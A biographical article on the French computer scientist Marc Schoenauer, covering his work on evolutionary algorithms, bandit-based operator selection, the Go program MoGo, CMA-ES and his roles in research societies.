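# Marc Schoenauer: from evolutionary computation at Inria to advising on French AI policy

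## From numerical analysis to evolutionary computation, 1975–2001

Marc Schoenauer is a French applied mathematician who became a specialist in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated selection and random variation. He worked for the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, until 2001 and then for Inria, the national research institute for computer science, where he has been emeritus since May 2024. In 2017 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani brought him into the team that would advise the French government on artificial intelligence. By then Schoenauer had worked on AI methods for about three decades, co-founded a machine-learning team at Inria and presided over the French Association for Artificial Intelligence.

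Schoenauer's training had little to do with computers. In 1975 he entered the École normale supérieure in Paris, a small, very selective school that trains many of France's researchers, and in 1977 he passed the agrégation, the competitive examination for teachers. In the Inria Alumni interview *Marc Schoenauer* (2026), he recalls that the mathematics students were given one week of Fortran and snubbed it. (Nearly everything on record about his career before 2001 comes from Schoenauer himself.) He then took up numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate solutions to equations and judge their accuracy. Jean-Claude Nédelec, who directed CMAP, the applied mathematics centre at École Polytechnique, approached him about a thesis, and Schoenauer says he never learned why. He defended it at the university Paris 6 in June 1980. His *short bio* (2025) lists the degree as a PhD, but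 his *Curriculum Vitae* (2016) calls it "not quite a PhD at that time".

The CNRS covers all the sciences and recruits through a committee for each field. Its researchers mostly work in laboratories shared with universities and schools. That year its mathematics committee had opened posts for applied mathematicians, and Schoenauer got one at CMAP. In the interview he dates this to 1980 in one place and 1981 in another, but he also says he had not yet defended his thesis, which fits only 1980.

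He stayed for 21 years but published few papers in the first decade. He had become enthusiastic about personal computers at a time when serious research ran on mainframes. His self-taught knowledge became useful when workstations arrived and the laboratory had no engineers who understood them. He and Joël Frelat, a mechanics researcher, installed and maintained a network for CMAP and Polytechnique's solid mechanics laboratory, and taught scientific computing to both. He says the CNRS left him alone, but his lack of publications was becoming a problem.

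### From expert systems to the inverse question

Schoenauer found a way out of numerical analysis through Michèle Sebag, whom he had met at the École normale. She had become interested in AI while working for the electronics company Thomson-CSF, and in 1990 she defended a thesis on machine learning funded by the solid mechanics laboratory. The two formed an informal team at Polytechnique to apply AI to numerical simulation, which both laboratories depended on.

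They started with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules supplied by human experts. Schoenauer (1997) writes in the summary of his habilitation (the French qualification for supervising research) that such technical fields often had no experts to consult, and he adds in his CV that expertise is very hard to get out of the experts who do exist. So he and Sebag switched to machine learning and had a program derive the rules from recorded cases.

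The rules answered what he calls the direct question, which is what happens when feature A has one value and feature B has another. They might predict, for example, that catastrophe C was likely. The engineers then wanted to know how to set A and B to avoid C. His CV gives an example from simulation. To compute how a part will behave, engineers divide it into a mesh of small cells, and a poor mesh gives inaccurate results. Once a program can predict that a mesh will do badly, the obvious next step is a program that produces a good one.

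This inverse question is an optimisation problem. Standard optimisers use the objective's slope to step downhill from the current point, so they need a smooth objective and variables that can change by small amounts. Schoenauer's problems mixed continuous settings with discrete choices, and their objectives were very rough. Sebag stayed with machine learning, while Schoenauer took on the optimisation, which was closer to his background. There he came across genetic algorithms, an early kind of evolutionary computation in which solutions are usually coded as strings and recombined. He dates this to the late 1980s in the habilitation summary, but in the interview he places it at a machine-learning conference in Austin in 1990. The summary was written in 1995, much closer to the events, but his recollection in the interview is more specific.

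### How an evolutionary algorithm works

This example takes its set-up from the slides of Schoenauer's talk *Evolutionary Topological Optimum Design*, but the scores are invented. A plate is clamped to a wall along one edge, and a load pulls on the opposite edge. The aim is to use as little material as possible without letting the plate bend too far. If the plate is divided into 20 by 10 cells, each either full or empty, there are $2^{200}$ possible designs (about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$), too many to try them all.

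1. **Coding.** Each design becomes an array of 200 ones and zeros. The program starts with a population of, say, 100 random arrays.
2. **Fitness.** A simulation computes how far each plate bends, $D$. The fitness function, the score by which the algorithm ranks candidates, is here $W + k \max(0, D - D_{lim})$, where $W$ is the share of cells that are full, $D_{lim}$ is the permitted bend and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Low scores are good. Let $D_{lim}$ be 20 and $k$ be 0.02. A half-full plate that bends by 18 scores 0.50. A lighter one, 35% full, that bends by 30 scores 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and ranks below it.
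3. **Selection.** The program draws two plates at random and keeps the better one as a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. Good plates can win several times.
4. **Crossover.** Two parents swap a rectangular block of cells. Swapping stretches of a 200-character string would be simpler, but in a string a cell and its neighbour one row down sit 20 places apart, and the cuts would favour some shapes over others for no mechanical reason.
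5. **Mutation.** A few random cells flip from full to empty or back.
6. **Replacement.** The program scores the offspring, which either replace their parents or compete with them for a place in the next generation. Then the cycle starts again from selection, until the best score stops improving.

The program needs no slope, only a simulator that solves the direct problem, so the method suited engineers who already had one. It requires many simulations, and users have to find a handful of settings (population size, the probabilities of crossover and mutation) by trial and error. Theory was little help with either problem. In *Mechanical inclusions identification by evolutionary computation*, Schoenauer, Kallel and Jouve (1996) concede that the strongest convergence proofs concerned convex functions, which can be optimised without an evolutionary algorithm.

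### Designing shapes

Schoenauer and Couro Kane, who wrote a thesis on the subject, ran the plate search in earnest in the mid-1990s. According to the slides, Kane's settings were 125 plates, 1,000 generations and around 80,000 simulations. Homogenization, the usual method at the time, was about a hundred times faster. It treats the plate as a material whose density varies continuously, so it can use gradients.

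*Available papers Chronological order*, the publication list of Schoenauer's Polytechnique team with its abstracts, describes what Kane and Schoenauer obtained with the extra computing. They found several different near-optimal shapes for one problem, shapes that withstand more than one load, and shapes under a load that acts on the surface being optimized, as water does on an underwater dome. They also handled materials that deform so much that the usual linear equations fail, and believed that these results were the first of their kind. Their first attempts with these materials produced structures that were not viable, so they had to add a limit on the stresses to the fitness function.

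The coding posed a deeper difficulty. The array has one entry for each cell of the mesh, so halving the width of the cells turns 200 entries into 800. Both theory and experiment suggested that the population had to grow in proportion, which put three-dimensional designs out of reach. Schoenauer's Voronoi coding instead describes a design as a list of points, each labelled full or empty, and every spot in the plate takes the label of the nearest point. A few dozen points can describe a plate, however fine the mesh. Mutation moves a point, flips its label, adds a point or deletes one. For crossover, the program draws a random line across two designs and exchanges the points on one side.

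The 1996 paper with Leila Kallel and François Jouve has the cleanest comparison of the codings. The task was to work out where a hard and a soft material lie inside a square part from the way the part deforms, a problem that steelmakers face when slag ends up in their steel. The fitness of a guess was the gap between its simulated displacements and the reference ones over 37 different loads. For the main comparison they ran each setting 21 times and reported the median, since a single run of a random search proves very little. On a mesh of 24 by 24 cells the array lost to the Voronoi coding on three of the four test shapes and roughly drew on the fourth, a checkerboard. They then varied the mesh for two of the shapes:

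| Median error, asymmetric shape | 12 × 12 mesh | 48 × 48 mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Array of cells | 0.0054 | 0.57 |
| Voronoi points | 0.00012 | 0.0003 |

The right-hand column is based on only one to three runs per coding, because each run took about ten hours, but the gap is very large. A third coding, which lists rectangular blocks of one material, did even better on this shape at both mesh sizes. The three authors recommend this third coding when one material is known to be scarce, and Voronoi points when in doubt.

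The finding about codings is solid, but it is unclear how far the results carry over to real steel. The reference displacements came from the same simulation program that scored the guesses. Adding random errors of 2% and 5% degraded the answers without ruining them, though only on an easy shape. With nine measuring points, as a real test might have, the method got the checkerboard right along the free edges and wrong near the clamped one. Schoenauer and colleagues also claim to have widely outperformed specialised numerical methods, but they report no run of such a method on the same data.

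### Handling constraints

The penalty weight $k$ in the illustration above is hard to choose. If $k$ is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the light plate that bends too far scores 0.45 and beats the sound one, so the search moves toward illegal designs. If $k$ is very high, the search never crosses an illegal region that might have led to a better design.

Schoenauer's first paper at the main genetic algorithms conference, *Constrained GA optimization* (Schoenauer and Xanthakis, 1993), addressed this problem without using penalties. The method evolved the population to satisfy the constraints one after another, then optimised the objective among the remaining designs. It worked on some truss structures where other genetic techniques had failed. It depends on keeping the population varied during the early stages, since a population that has converged covers only a small part of the permitted region. The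 method also suited problems such as generating test data for software, where some constraints cannot be computed until others hold.

Schoenauer wrote a survey, *Evolutionary Algorithms for Constrained Parameter Optimization Problems* (1996), with Zbigniew Michalewicz, then at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. They wrote that evolutionary methods had produced no significant breakthrough in nonlinear programming because they had not dealt with constraints systematically, and that results on many test cases had been "disappointing". They reviewed the existing approaches and supplied eleven test problems for future methods. Later researchers working on penalties concluded from the survey that a simple fixed penalty works more reliably across problems than elaborate schemes, which may do well on one problem and badly on the next. With Dasgupta and another co-author, Schoenauer and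 Michalewicz also worked through three industrial cases in *Evolutionary algorithms for constrained engineering problems* (1996): a truss, a composite plate and the scheduling of power stations.

The pair's own proposal started from the observation that the best solution often lies exactly on the edge of what the constraints permit. The lightest acceptable plate, for instance, usually bends as far as it may. So why search anywhere else? Schoenauer and Michalewicz (1996), in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility*, show how to stay on that edge, using an algorithm from other work by Michalewicz. One test problem requires that the product of all the variables be at least 0.75. Start with designs whose product is exactly 0.75, and combine parents $x$ and $y$ by

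$$z_i = x_i^{a}\, y_i^{1-a}, \quad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The product of the offspring's variables is then $0.75^{a} \times 0.75^{1-a} = 0.75$, so crossover always produces offspring on the edge. Mutation multiplies one variable by a number and divides another by the same number, which also leaves the product unchanged.

With 20 variables, every run reached 0.80 (higher is better here) within 4,000 generations, and the best reached 0.8036. An earlier genetic algorithm with a penalty had reached about 0.76. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, which used 120,000 evaluations (4,000 generations of 30 candidates) against 20,000 for the older result. The more serious limit is that the trick needs a constraint with a simple formula. For a general surface, the natural equivalent is to move along the shortest curves between points, which Schoenauer and Michalewicz admit are usually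 intractable to compute.

With Sebag, he also used machine learning to steer evolution. In a 1994 paper, they collected examples of crossovers that had helped or hurt, learned rules to tell them apart, and let the algorithm perform only the promising ones. In a later geophysics study, the algorithm found underground structures that matched the geophysical fitness criterion almost perfectly but were physically absurd. Schoenauer and his co-authors treated this as a way to debug the criterion.

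### The habilitation and the move to Inria

Schoenauer wrote his habilitation summary in November 1995, when he led what had become the Artificial Evolution and Machine Learning Team at Polytechnique. In it, he argued that evolutionary computation belonged in the standard toolbox of numerical analysis. He defended his habilitation in 1997, in January according to his CV. The laboratory's database gives the date as "01/06/1997", which is 1 June in French order but 6 January in American order, so the two sources may well agree.

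Schoenauer writes in his CV that the CNRS mathematics committee, which judged his career, did not understand his move toward computer science. He says this led him to apply for a senior post at Inria, where "Applied Maths and Computer Science breathe the same air". By then he had held the same CNRS grade since 1985, which may also have influenced him, though he does not say so.

In the interview he tells the story more cheerfully and doesn't mention the committee. He says he applied after a chance meeting with Gilles Kahn, one of Inria's leaders. He was already well known abroad, because CMAP had for years paid for him to attend conferences even when he had no paper to give, and he had helped organise the French artificial evolution community and the European network Evonet. Until then people had seen the competition as a way to promote Inria's own staff, and since he hardly expected to win,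 he felt little pressure.

Inria was smaller than the CNRS and kept to computer science and related mathematics. Its basic unit was the project-team, a small group with its own programme and budget. He says some people at the CNRS looked down on Inria because they believed its researchers had to live off industrial contracts. His experience was the opposite. He had signed his first contracts at the CNRS and done all the paperwork himself, whereas Inria had staff for that. He had never seen a CNRS official in twenty years, but Kahn and Bernard Larrouturou asked to meet him within weeks of his arrival at Inria. He joined Fractales, his colleague Evelyne Lutton's team at Rocquencourt, west of Paris, and stayed until he and Sebag founded the TAO team in 2003.

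## The TAO and TAU teams at Saclay, from 2003

Schoenauer had joined Inria as it was beginning to grow quickly. In 2002 it opened a centre called Futurs, an incubator for later centres at Saclay, Lille and Bordeaux, and Futurs wanted joint teams with Université Paris-Sud. Sebag, who had moved from the mechanics section of the CNRS to the computing one, already headed the Inference and Learning group at LRI, the university's computer science laboratory. In 2003 she and Schoenauer merged part of that group with part of Fractales to form TAO, short for *Thème Apprentissage et Optimisation* (learning and optimisation theme).

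Schoenauer and Sebag led TAO together, although Inria wanted one person in charge. In the Inria Alumni interview, Schoenauer explains only that they were keen to share the job. It probably helped that each brought expertise in one half of the team's subject.

TAO was founded on the idea that machine learning and optimisation belong together. Training a model is an optimisation problem, because it means searching for the parameters that give the smallest error. An optimiser also gathers data about its objective every time it scores a candidate, and a learning program can use those data to decide what to try next. In his 2023 CV, Schoenauer calls the founding idea "something obvious now, but original at that time". Neural networks and support vector machines already learned by minimising an error in 2003, but using learning to guide optimisation was less common. He and Sebag had been working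 on this since their 1994 paper on learning which crossovers help, and much of his work at TAO continued it.

The team had 12 permanent members by 2013 and organised itself into overlapping interest groups. One, Crossing the Chasm, took its name from a marketing book about selling new technology to ordinary customers. Its members wanted algorithms that set their own parameters, so that people outside research laboratories could use them.

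### Choosing operators with a bandit

An evolutionary algorithm usually has several variation operators (different kinds of crossover and mutation), and somebody has to decide how often to apply each. The best frequencies differ between problems and change during a run. For example, large jumps may help early on and small adjustments later.

DaCosta, Fialho and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Operator Selection with Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat the decision as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs while still learning about them. Schoenauer and Sebag were the other two authors, and Álvaro Fialho went on to write his thesis on automatic parameter setting. Each operator is an option, and its payoff is some measure of how much its offspring improve. The program always applies the operator $j$ with the highest value of

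$$\hat p_j + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_j}},$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the operator's average reward so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the program has used it, and $N$ is the total for all operators. The second term is a bonus for operators with a short record. In the original rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, $c$ is $\sqrt 2$. If the payoffs never change, the total loss compared with always picking the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, and no rule can improve on that rate.

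Suppose operator A has averaged 0.6 over 80 uses and operator B 0.4 over 20. With $c = \sqrt 2$, A scores 0.94 and B 1.08, so the program tries B again. With $c = 0.5$, the bonus is smaller and A scores higher, at 0.72 to B's 0.64.

Now suppose A stops working and earns nothing from here on. Because of its good record, A would have to fail 40 times in a row before its average fell to B's 0.4. B would get some turns in the meantime because of its bonus, but the program would still waste many evaluations on A.

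DaCosta and colleagues therefore added the Page-Hinkley test, a standard statistical check for sudden changes. After each use of an operator, the program takes the latest reward, subtracts the operator's average, adds a small tolerance $\delta$, and adds the result to a running sum. The sum creeps upward while the operator performs as usual and drops when its rewards do. Once it is more than a threshold $\lambda$ below its highest value, the program erases the records of all the operators and starts learning again. If A had earned a steady 0.6 until its collapse, then with $\delta = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 2$ the alarm would go off at the fifth failure. A lower threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. (The paper's step-by-step listing has the subtraction the other way round, which would detect rises. Its definition of the test, followed here, detects falls.)

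The experiments used five artificial operators instead of an actual evolutionary algorithm. The operators gave rewards from known distributions, which they swapped every 50 or 200 steps, for ten periods in all. In the uniform scenario, the best operator gave between 4 and 6, the next between 3 and 5, and so on. In the Boolean scenario, every operator gave either 10 or nothing, with the same average rewards as in the uniform scenario. The comparison methods were Probability Matching, which picks operators roughly in proportion to their estimated rewards, and Adaptive Pursuit, which shifts most choices to the operator with the highest current estimate. The team tuned every method for each scenario and averaged 100 runs per setting. Always choosing the best operator would give an average total reward of 2,500 with short periods and 10,000 with long ones, and choosing at random would give 60%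 of that.

| Average total reward | Probability Matching | Adaptive Pursuit | Plain bandit | Bandit with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50 steps | 1,800 | 2,120 | 2,250 | 2,240 |
| Uniform, 200 steps | 7,360 | 9,190 | 9,460 | 9,790 |
| Boolean, 50 steps | 1,820 | 1,840 | 1,890 | 1,850 |
| Boolean, 200 steps | 7,900 | 8,130 | 8,190 | 7,710 |

The bandit columns report results for the better of two ways of scaling the rewards. In a third scenario, with rare but very large payoffs, every method did little better than chance.

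The bandit rule did well, but the restarts clearly helped in only one case out of four, and in the last row they made it worse than Probability Matching. False alarms are a likely reason, because an operator that gives no reward half the time will often fail five times in a row without having changed. The method also has its own settings ($\lambda$, $\delta$ and the scaling), a drawback in a step toward algorithms that need no tuning. DaCosta and colleagues left setting them automatically, and testing the method inside a real evolutionary run, to further work.

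The paper was nevertheless influential. In 2018 it won the Impact Award of SIGEVO, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on genetic and evolutionary computation. The award goes to highly cited papers from the group's main conference ten years earlier that its executive committee considers seminal. Schoenauer chaired SIGEVO at the time, so later researchers' assessments are better evidence of the paper's influence. *Rethinking Selection in Generational Genetic Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) calls it the pioneering work on bandits for operator selection and lists several methods that followed it. Belluz and colleagues proposed one of these in *Operator Selection using Improved Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015). They object that updating after every application can make early luck reinforce itself and hinders the evaluation of many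 candidates in parallel, one of the main attractions of evolutionary computation.

### MoGo

MoGo, TAO's best-known product, used the same kind of rule to play Go. It began during Yizao Wang's internship at Inria and École Polytechnique, according to computer-go.info, and Wang developed it with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. A presentation by Audibert, Chaslot and colleagues lists ten people for the program, not including Schoenauer. In his 2016 CV, Schoenauer writes of TAO's themes that "I only marginally contribute to some of them", then immediately introduces MoGo as the team's most visible success. He co-wrote a survey of the methods, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), with Gelly, Kocsis and others, but its material first appeared in three papers by other people.

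The methods that had worked for chess did not work for Go. A player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead. Monte-Carlo programs avoid the formula by playing a position out to the end many times with partly random moves and counting the wins. The hard part is dividing the simulations among the moves. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed an algorithm, UCT, that treats each position as a bandit, with the possible moves as the options. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, by Wang and Gelly, presents MoGo as the first Go program to use UCT.

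The program stores a tree of positions and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It descends from the current position, always taking the move with the highest score. The score is the formula above, with the share of simulations won as the average reward.
2. When it leaves the stored tree, it plays semi-random moves until the game ends.
3. It adds the result to the record of every stored position it passed through.
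4. It adds the first new position to the tree.

Promising lines therefore get most of the simulations, and the tree grows deepest where the good moves are.

Much of MoGo's strength came from the semi-random moves. To choose one, the program used handcrafted patterns to look for a sensible reply close to the previous move, and played at random if it found none. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues (2010), in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go*, explain that making the simulated players stronger could make the whole program weaker. MoGo's developers therefore judged each change by whether the complete program played better, even when they could not explain why.

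A later improvement to MoGo shared results between positions, so that a move earned credit for a win even if it was played later in the simulation. MoGo then had a rough estimate for almost every move after few simulations, and the best value of $c$ turned out to be zero, which removed part of the bandit rule. Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues suggest this happened because the bandit rule assumes that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, and sharing results breaks that assumption.

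MoGo's main wins against professionals were these. (A handicap is the number of stones the weaker player puts down before the game starts, and nine is the usual maximum.)

| Date | Board | Handicap | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9 × 9, ten minutes a side | none | Guo Juan, 5 dan |
| 2008 | 9 × 9, longer time limits | none | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan |
| 7 August 2008 | 19 × 19 | 9 stones | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan |
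| 2009 | 19 × 19 | 7 stones | Chou-Hsun Chou, 9 dan |
| 2009 | 19 × 19 | 6 stones | a 1 dan professional |

The first of these wins was also the first by any program over a professional on the small board. The August 2008 game was the first such win on the full board with a handicap; LRI's *MoGo goes on challenging best human players* (2008) gives the date. The seven-stone win makes the programs of the time look stronger than they were. A few months later, four leading programs played Chou in South Korea, and none could beat him on the full board with the same handicap. Rimmel and colleagues concluded that such a win was still almost impossible.

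Less is documented about MoGo's results against other programs. Gelly, Wang and colleagues rated it as top level on the two smaller boards in *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* (2006). Gelly and Silver write in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (2011) that it was the first program to reach dan (master) level on the 9 × 9 board. Schoenauer's CV also lists a world championship among programs but gives no year.

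In the interview he calls MoGo a precursor of DeepMind's programs. David Silver, Gelly's co-author, later led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo, which kept the tree search and added neural networks to propose moves and evaluate positions.

### CMA-ES and the planner

TAO did not invent CMA-ES, its other major success. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier had devised it in Berlin in the 1990s. The letters stand for "covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy", and it optimises problems with continuous variables. In each generation the program draws candidates

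$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal N(0, C),$$

so they form a cloud around a centre $m$. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the cloud and the matrix $C$ its shape. The program ranks the candidates, moves $m$ toward the best ones and changes $C$ so that the next cloud stretches in the directions that led to them. If the good solutions lie along a narrow diagonal valley, a round cloud mostly hits the walls, but after some generations the cloud itself becomes narrow and diagonal. The method uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it needs no gradient.

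Schoenauer says the algorithm matured thanks to the recruitment of Anne Auger in 2006 and Hansen in 2009. He had co-supervised Auger's thesis, and in 2004 he, Auger and N. Vanhaecke published a variant that used a least-squares approximation to adapt the matrix. Hansen had already worked with TAO for three years through Inria's joint laboratory with Microsoft.

Schoenauer made his later contributions mainly through work with Ilya Loshchilov, a doctoral student he and Sebag supervised. The three combined CMA-ES with surrogate models, which are quick-to-compute approximations of the objective learned from candidates already scored. This applied the team's founding idea very directly. In 2014 they and Hansen also won a best paper award for a way to adjust the algorithm's internal settings during a run. Hansen, Auger and three co-authors received SIGEVO's 2020 Impact Award for a comparison of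 31 optimisers on a common set of problems.

Schoenauer was more directly involved in DAE-YAHSP, an evolutionary planner he built with Johann Dréo, Pierre Savéant and Vincent Vidal. A planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The evolutionary part of DAE-YAHSP searches for good intermediate states, and Vidal's conventional planner, YAHSP, fills in the actions between them. At the Seventh International Planning Competition in May 2011, DAE-YAHSP won the track for problems in which actions take time and plans need not be optimal.

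### Fitness functions taken literally

Schoenauer also co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* with 52 others, with Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune listed first. It was released as a preprint in 2018 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The paper collects anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them, often by scoring well on a fitness function without doing what the researchers intended. In one case, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move across the ground, so he rewarded speed. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that briefly gained speed by falling over instead of walking.

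The paper has so many authors that Schoenauer's contribution is hard to judge from his name on it, but he knew the problem from the absurd underground structures in his own geophysics study.

### From TAO to TAU

In 2017 the team became TAU, for "Tackling the Underspecified". Auger and Hansen had left the year before to set up on their own, and Auger became head of RandOpt, another Inria team at Saclay. Three others, Teytaud, Yann Ollivier and the professor Isabelle Guyon, left for what Schoenauer calls "deep tech". Meanwhile Cyril Furtlehner, a statistical physicist whom TAO had recruited in 2007, had built up a group on the links between physics and learning.

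The team's remaining optimisation work focused for a while on AutoML, the automatic choice and tuning of algorithms. François Gonard, a doctoral student of Schoenauer and Sebag, won the Open Algorithm Selection Challenge in 2017, according to Schoenauer's LRI home page. In 2019 Herilalaina Rakotoarison, Schoenauer and Sebag applied Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind MoGo, to AutoML. Schoenauer says in the interview that the optimisation side of the team has since almost disappeared.

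He lists the current themes as explainability and causality, frugality, and the detection and correction of bias, along with the links to statistical physics and a large effort on physical simulation. His own publications in the computer science bibliography dblp fit most of this list, though none of the titles since 2017 concerns bias:

- **Causality.** A 2025 position paper with Audrey Poinsot and others argues that causal machine learning needs rigorous experiments on synthetic data before more people will adopt it. With real data, researchers seldom know the true effect of a cause, so they cannot check whether a method has found it. A second paper that year offers a generator of such test cases.
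- **Explainability.** He and Alessandro Ferreira Leite published a method for symbolic regression in 2025. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, and a person can read a short formula in a way that nobody can read a neural network.
- **Frugality.** Another 2025 paper looks for the best use of mixtures of experts in image classification. These are networks that switch on only some of their parts for each input, which saves computation.

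In his simulation work, Schoenauer returned to the engineering problems he started with. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked with Guyon, Benjamin Donnot and others on neural networks that predict the behaviour of power grids. He then worked with Matthieu Nastorg and other colleagues on Poisson-like equations, which arise in fluid flow, for example. In one 2024 paper a neural network solves the equations, while in another it prepares them so that a conventional solver can finish faster. The second approach is easier to trust because the conventional solver can still check how closely its answer satisfies the equations.

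Optimisation has remained a larger part of his own work than of the team's. He still publishes with Teytaud, and their recent papers apply it to language models. In a paper from December 2024, they used evolution to improve the text a model receives before a mathematics problem. In another, from 2025, they replaced gradients with an evolutionary search in the last stage of training and proved limits on how much the model can reveal about its training data.

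## Journals and learned societies, 1995–2025

Schoenauer started working on genetic algorithms before the subject had a journal of its own. The oldest, *Evolutionary Computation*, dates from 1993, and GECCO, the field's annual conference, dates from 1999. Until a field has outlets like these, outsiders judge its papers, and Schoenauer believed that the outsiders on his CNRS committee had not understood his work. From 1995 he spent a good part of his time helping to build the field's journals and conferences.

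### Evolution Artificielle, Evonet and PPSN

In 1995 Schoenauer became founding president of Evolution Artificielle, the French society for evolutionary computation, which runs a conference of the same name every two years. According to his 2016 CV, half of the conference's submissions and half of its audience came from abroad, the programme committee was international, and at least three people reviewed each paper. The committee never accepted more than half of the submissions. GECCO is stricter (it accepted 36% in 2025), but a new society could easily have accepted more. Springer published selected papers after each conference in its *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*. Schoenauer stepped down as president in 2003 according to the CV, or in 2002 according to his short bio.

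Evonet was a publicly funded European network of excellence that linked evolutionary computation groups in different countries. Schoenauer sat on its executive committee throughout its existence, which he dates to 1996–2002 on his LRI home page and to 1997–2003 in his CV. He ran its electronic communications, having spent years maintaining a computer network at Polytechnique. He later looked after the website of ONCE-CS, a European project on complex systems that ran from 2004 to 2007. The site continued after the project ended and became a registry offering web hosting to researchers in the field.

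Parallel Problem Solving from Nature (PPSN) takes place every two years and is, by Schoenauer's account, the largest evolutionary computation conference in Europe. He joined its steering committee in 1998, co-chaired the programme that year and was general chair in 2000. Between those two conferences, he was technical chair of the rival congress run by the engineering society IEEE. He was also the local organiser of the first EuroGP, a conference on the evolution of computer programs, in Paris in 1998. EuroGP was the first event of EvoStar, a group of European conferences whose organisers gave him an award in 2008 for his contribution to the field.

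### From ISGEC to SIGEVO

Schoenauer joined the executive board of the International Society for Genetic and Evolutionary Computation (ISGEC) in 2001, and the society made him a Senior Fellow in July 2004. In 2005 ISGEC became SIGEVO, part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large learned society for all of computing. SIGEVO runs GECCO, which had absorbed the older conference where Schoenauer presented his 1993 paper on constraints, and Foundations of Genetic Algorithms, a smaller theory conference held every two years.

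The change brought a small field into a big organisation, but did not immediately give it standing there. Schoenauer notes on his home page that ISGEC's fellows did not become ACM Fellows. According to SIGEVO, Darrell Whitley, who gave the group's chair lecture in 2020, was the first person to become an ACM Fellow for contributions to evolutionary computation.

Schoenauer was re-elected to SIGEVO's board in 2007, was secretary from 2011 to 2015 and then chaired the group until 2019. There is little public record of his decisions as chair. In 2019 SIGEVO created an award for the best doctoral dissertation, according to its autumn 2020 newsletter, but he left the post that year, so his successor may have made the decision.

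The chair lectures are better documented. Stephanie Forrest spoke in 2016 on the biology of software, and Hod Lipson in 2017 on curious and creative machines. David Goldberg, who wrote the best-known early textbook on genetic algorithms, spoke in 2018. Ingo Rechenberg spoke in 2019. He was one of the inventors of evolution strategies, the German tradition from which CMA-ES descends. The lecture's name suggests that the chair picks the speaker. If so, Schoenauer used his last two invitations for pioneers of genetic algorithms and evolution strategies, which had developed separately.

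GECCO's location also seems to affect how many papers it receives. In SIGEVO's winter 2025 newsletter, Gabriela Ochoa and Bogdan Filipič plot submissions since 2005 and find that they rose when the conference was in Europe and fell when it was in the United States, most clearly up to 2013. Submissions changed less when GECCO went elsewhere, as it did in 2014 (Vancouver), 2018 (Kyoto) and 2024 (Melbourne). Schoenauer was secretary in 2014 and chair in 2018, though the board probably chose the venues well in advance.

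### Editing for two communities

Schoenauer was editor in chief of *Evolutionary Computation*, an MIT Press journal, from September 2002 to December 2009. He had been an associate editor of a competing journal, the *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, since its creation in 1996, and he gave up that post a year or two after taking on the MIT journal.

In his CV, Schoenauer lists no changes he made at *Evolutionary Computation*, but he explains that he tried to refuse every invitation to organise a conference because editing was already "a lot of time given to the community" and he had done his share in the 1990s. He made exceptions for Evolution Artificielle and for a 2005 conference on complex systems in Paris, which ONCE-CS had committed to deliver.

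From 2013 to 2024 he also edited for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which served a separate research community with its own conferences and reviewers. His one-page CV (Schoenauer, 2023) lists the conferences where he has published by field, with GECCO and PPSN under evolutionary computation, NeurIPS and ICML under machine learning and AI, and none under both. For six of his years at the journal, he was also secretary or chair of SIGEVO, a society for evolutionary computation researchers.

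Schoenauer had also tried to give the two a common meeting place through LION (Learning and Intelligent Optimization), a conference on search methods that adapt as they run, whether or not they are evolutionary. Its subject is close to the founding idea of TAO. He helped organise the series in its early years, joined its steering committee, and ran the January 2012 edition with Youssef Hamadi of Microsoft Research.

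### President of AFIA

The French Association for Artificial Intelligence (AFIA) covers all of AI and admits companies as well as researchers. In Schoenauer's time, its corporate members included Peugeot, the software firm ILOG and the French Petroleum Institute. Sebag (2006), in *Rapport Moral*, lists its activities: a bulletin, an online journal called JEDAI, a "platform" that brought several specialised conferences together in one place, a web portal, other events, honours and memberships. One of AFIA's working groups brought AI researchers together with control engineers, who had their own methods for diagnosing faults in machines. Every two years, AFIA also ran a conference, RFIA, with the French pattern recognition society.

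Schoenauer sat on AFIA's executive committee from 1998 to 2011. He became the association's president between April and October 2002. Its special issue for the ECAI conference still listed Bertrand Braunschweig as president in April, and its autumn *Bulletin* listed Schoenauer in October. Most of the association's members seem to have worked on different kinds of AI from his. The *Bulletin*'s special sections in those years covered fault diagnosis, the semantic web, information systems and planning, fields where programs mostly reason with knowledge that people have written down.

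This may be why he used his president's message in AFIA's June 2003 *Bulletin* to ask what AI was. (He wrote it after the summer; the bulletin often came out late.) He wrote that many people still dreamed of a machine that talks to us and understands us, while many others, unfortunately including people in industry, had tired of waiting and moved on to complex systems, swarm intelligence or artificial life. He thought both camps wanted much the same thing, to work at the limit of what is feasible.

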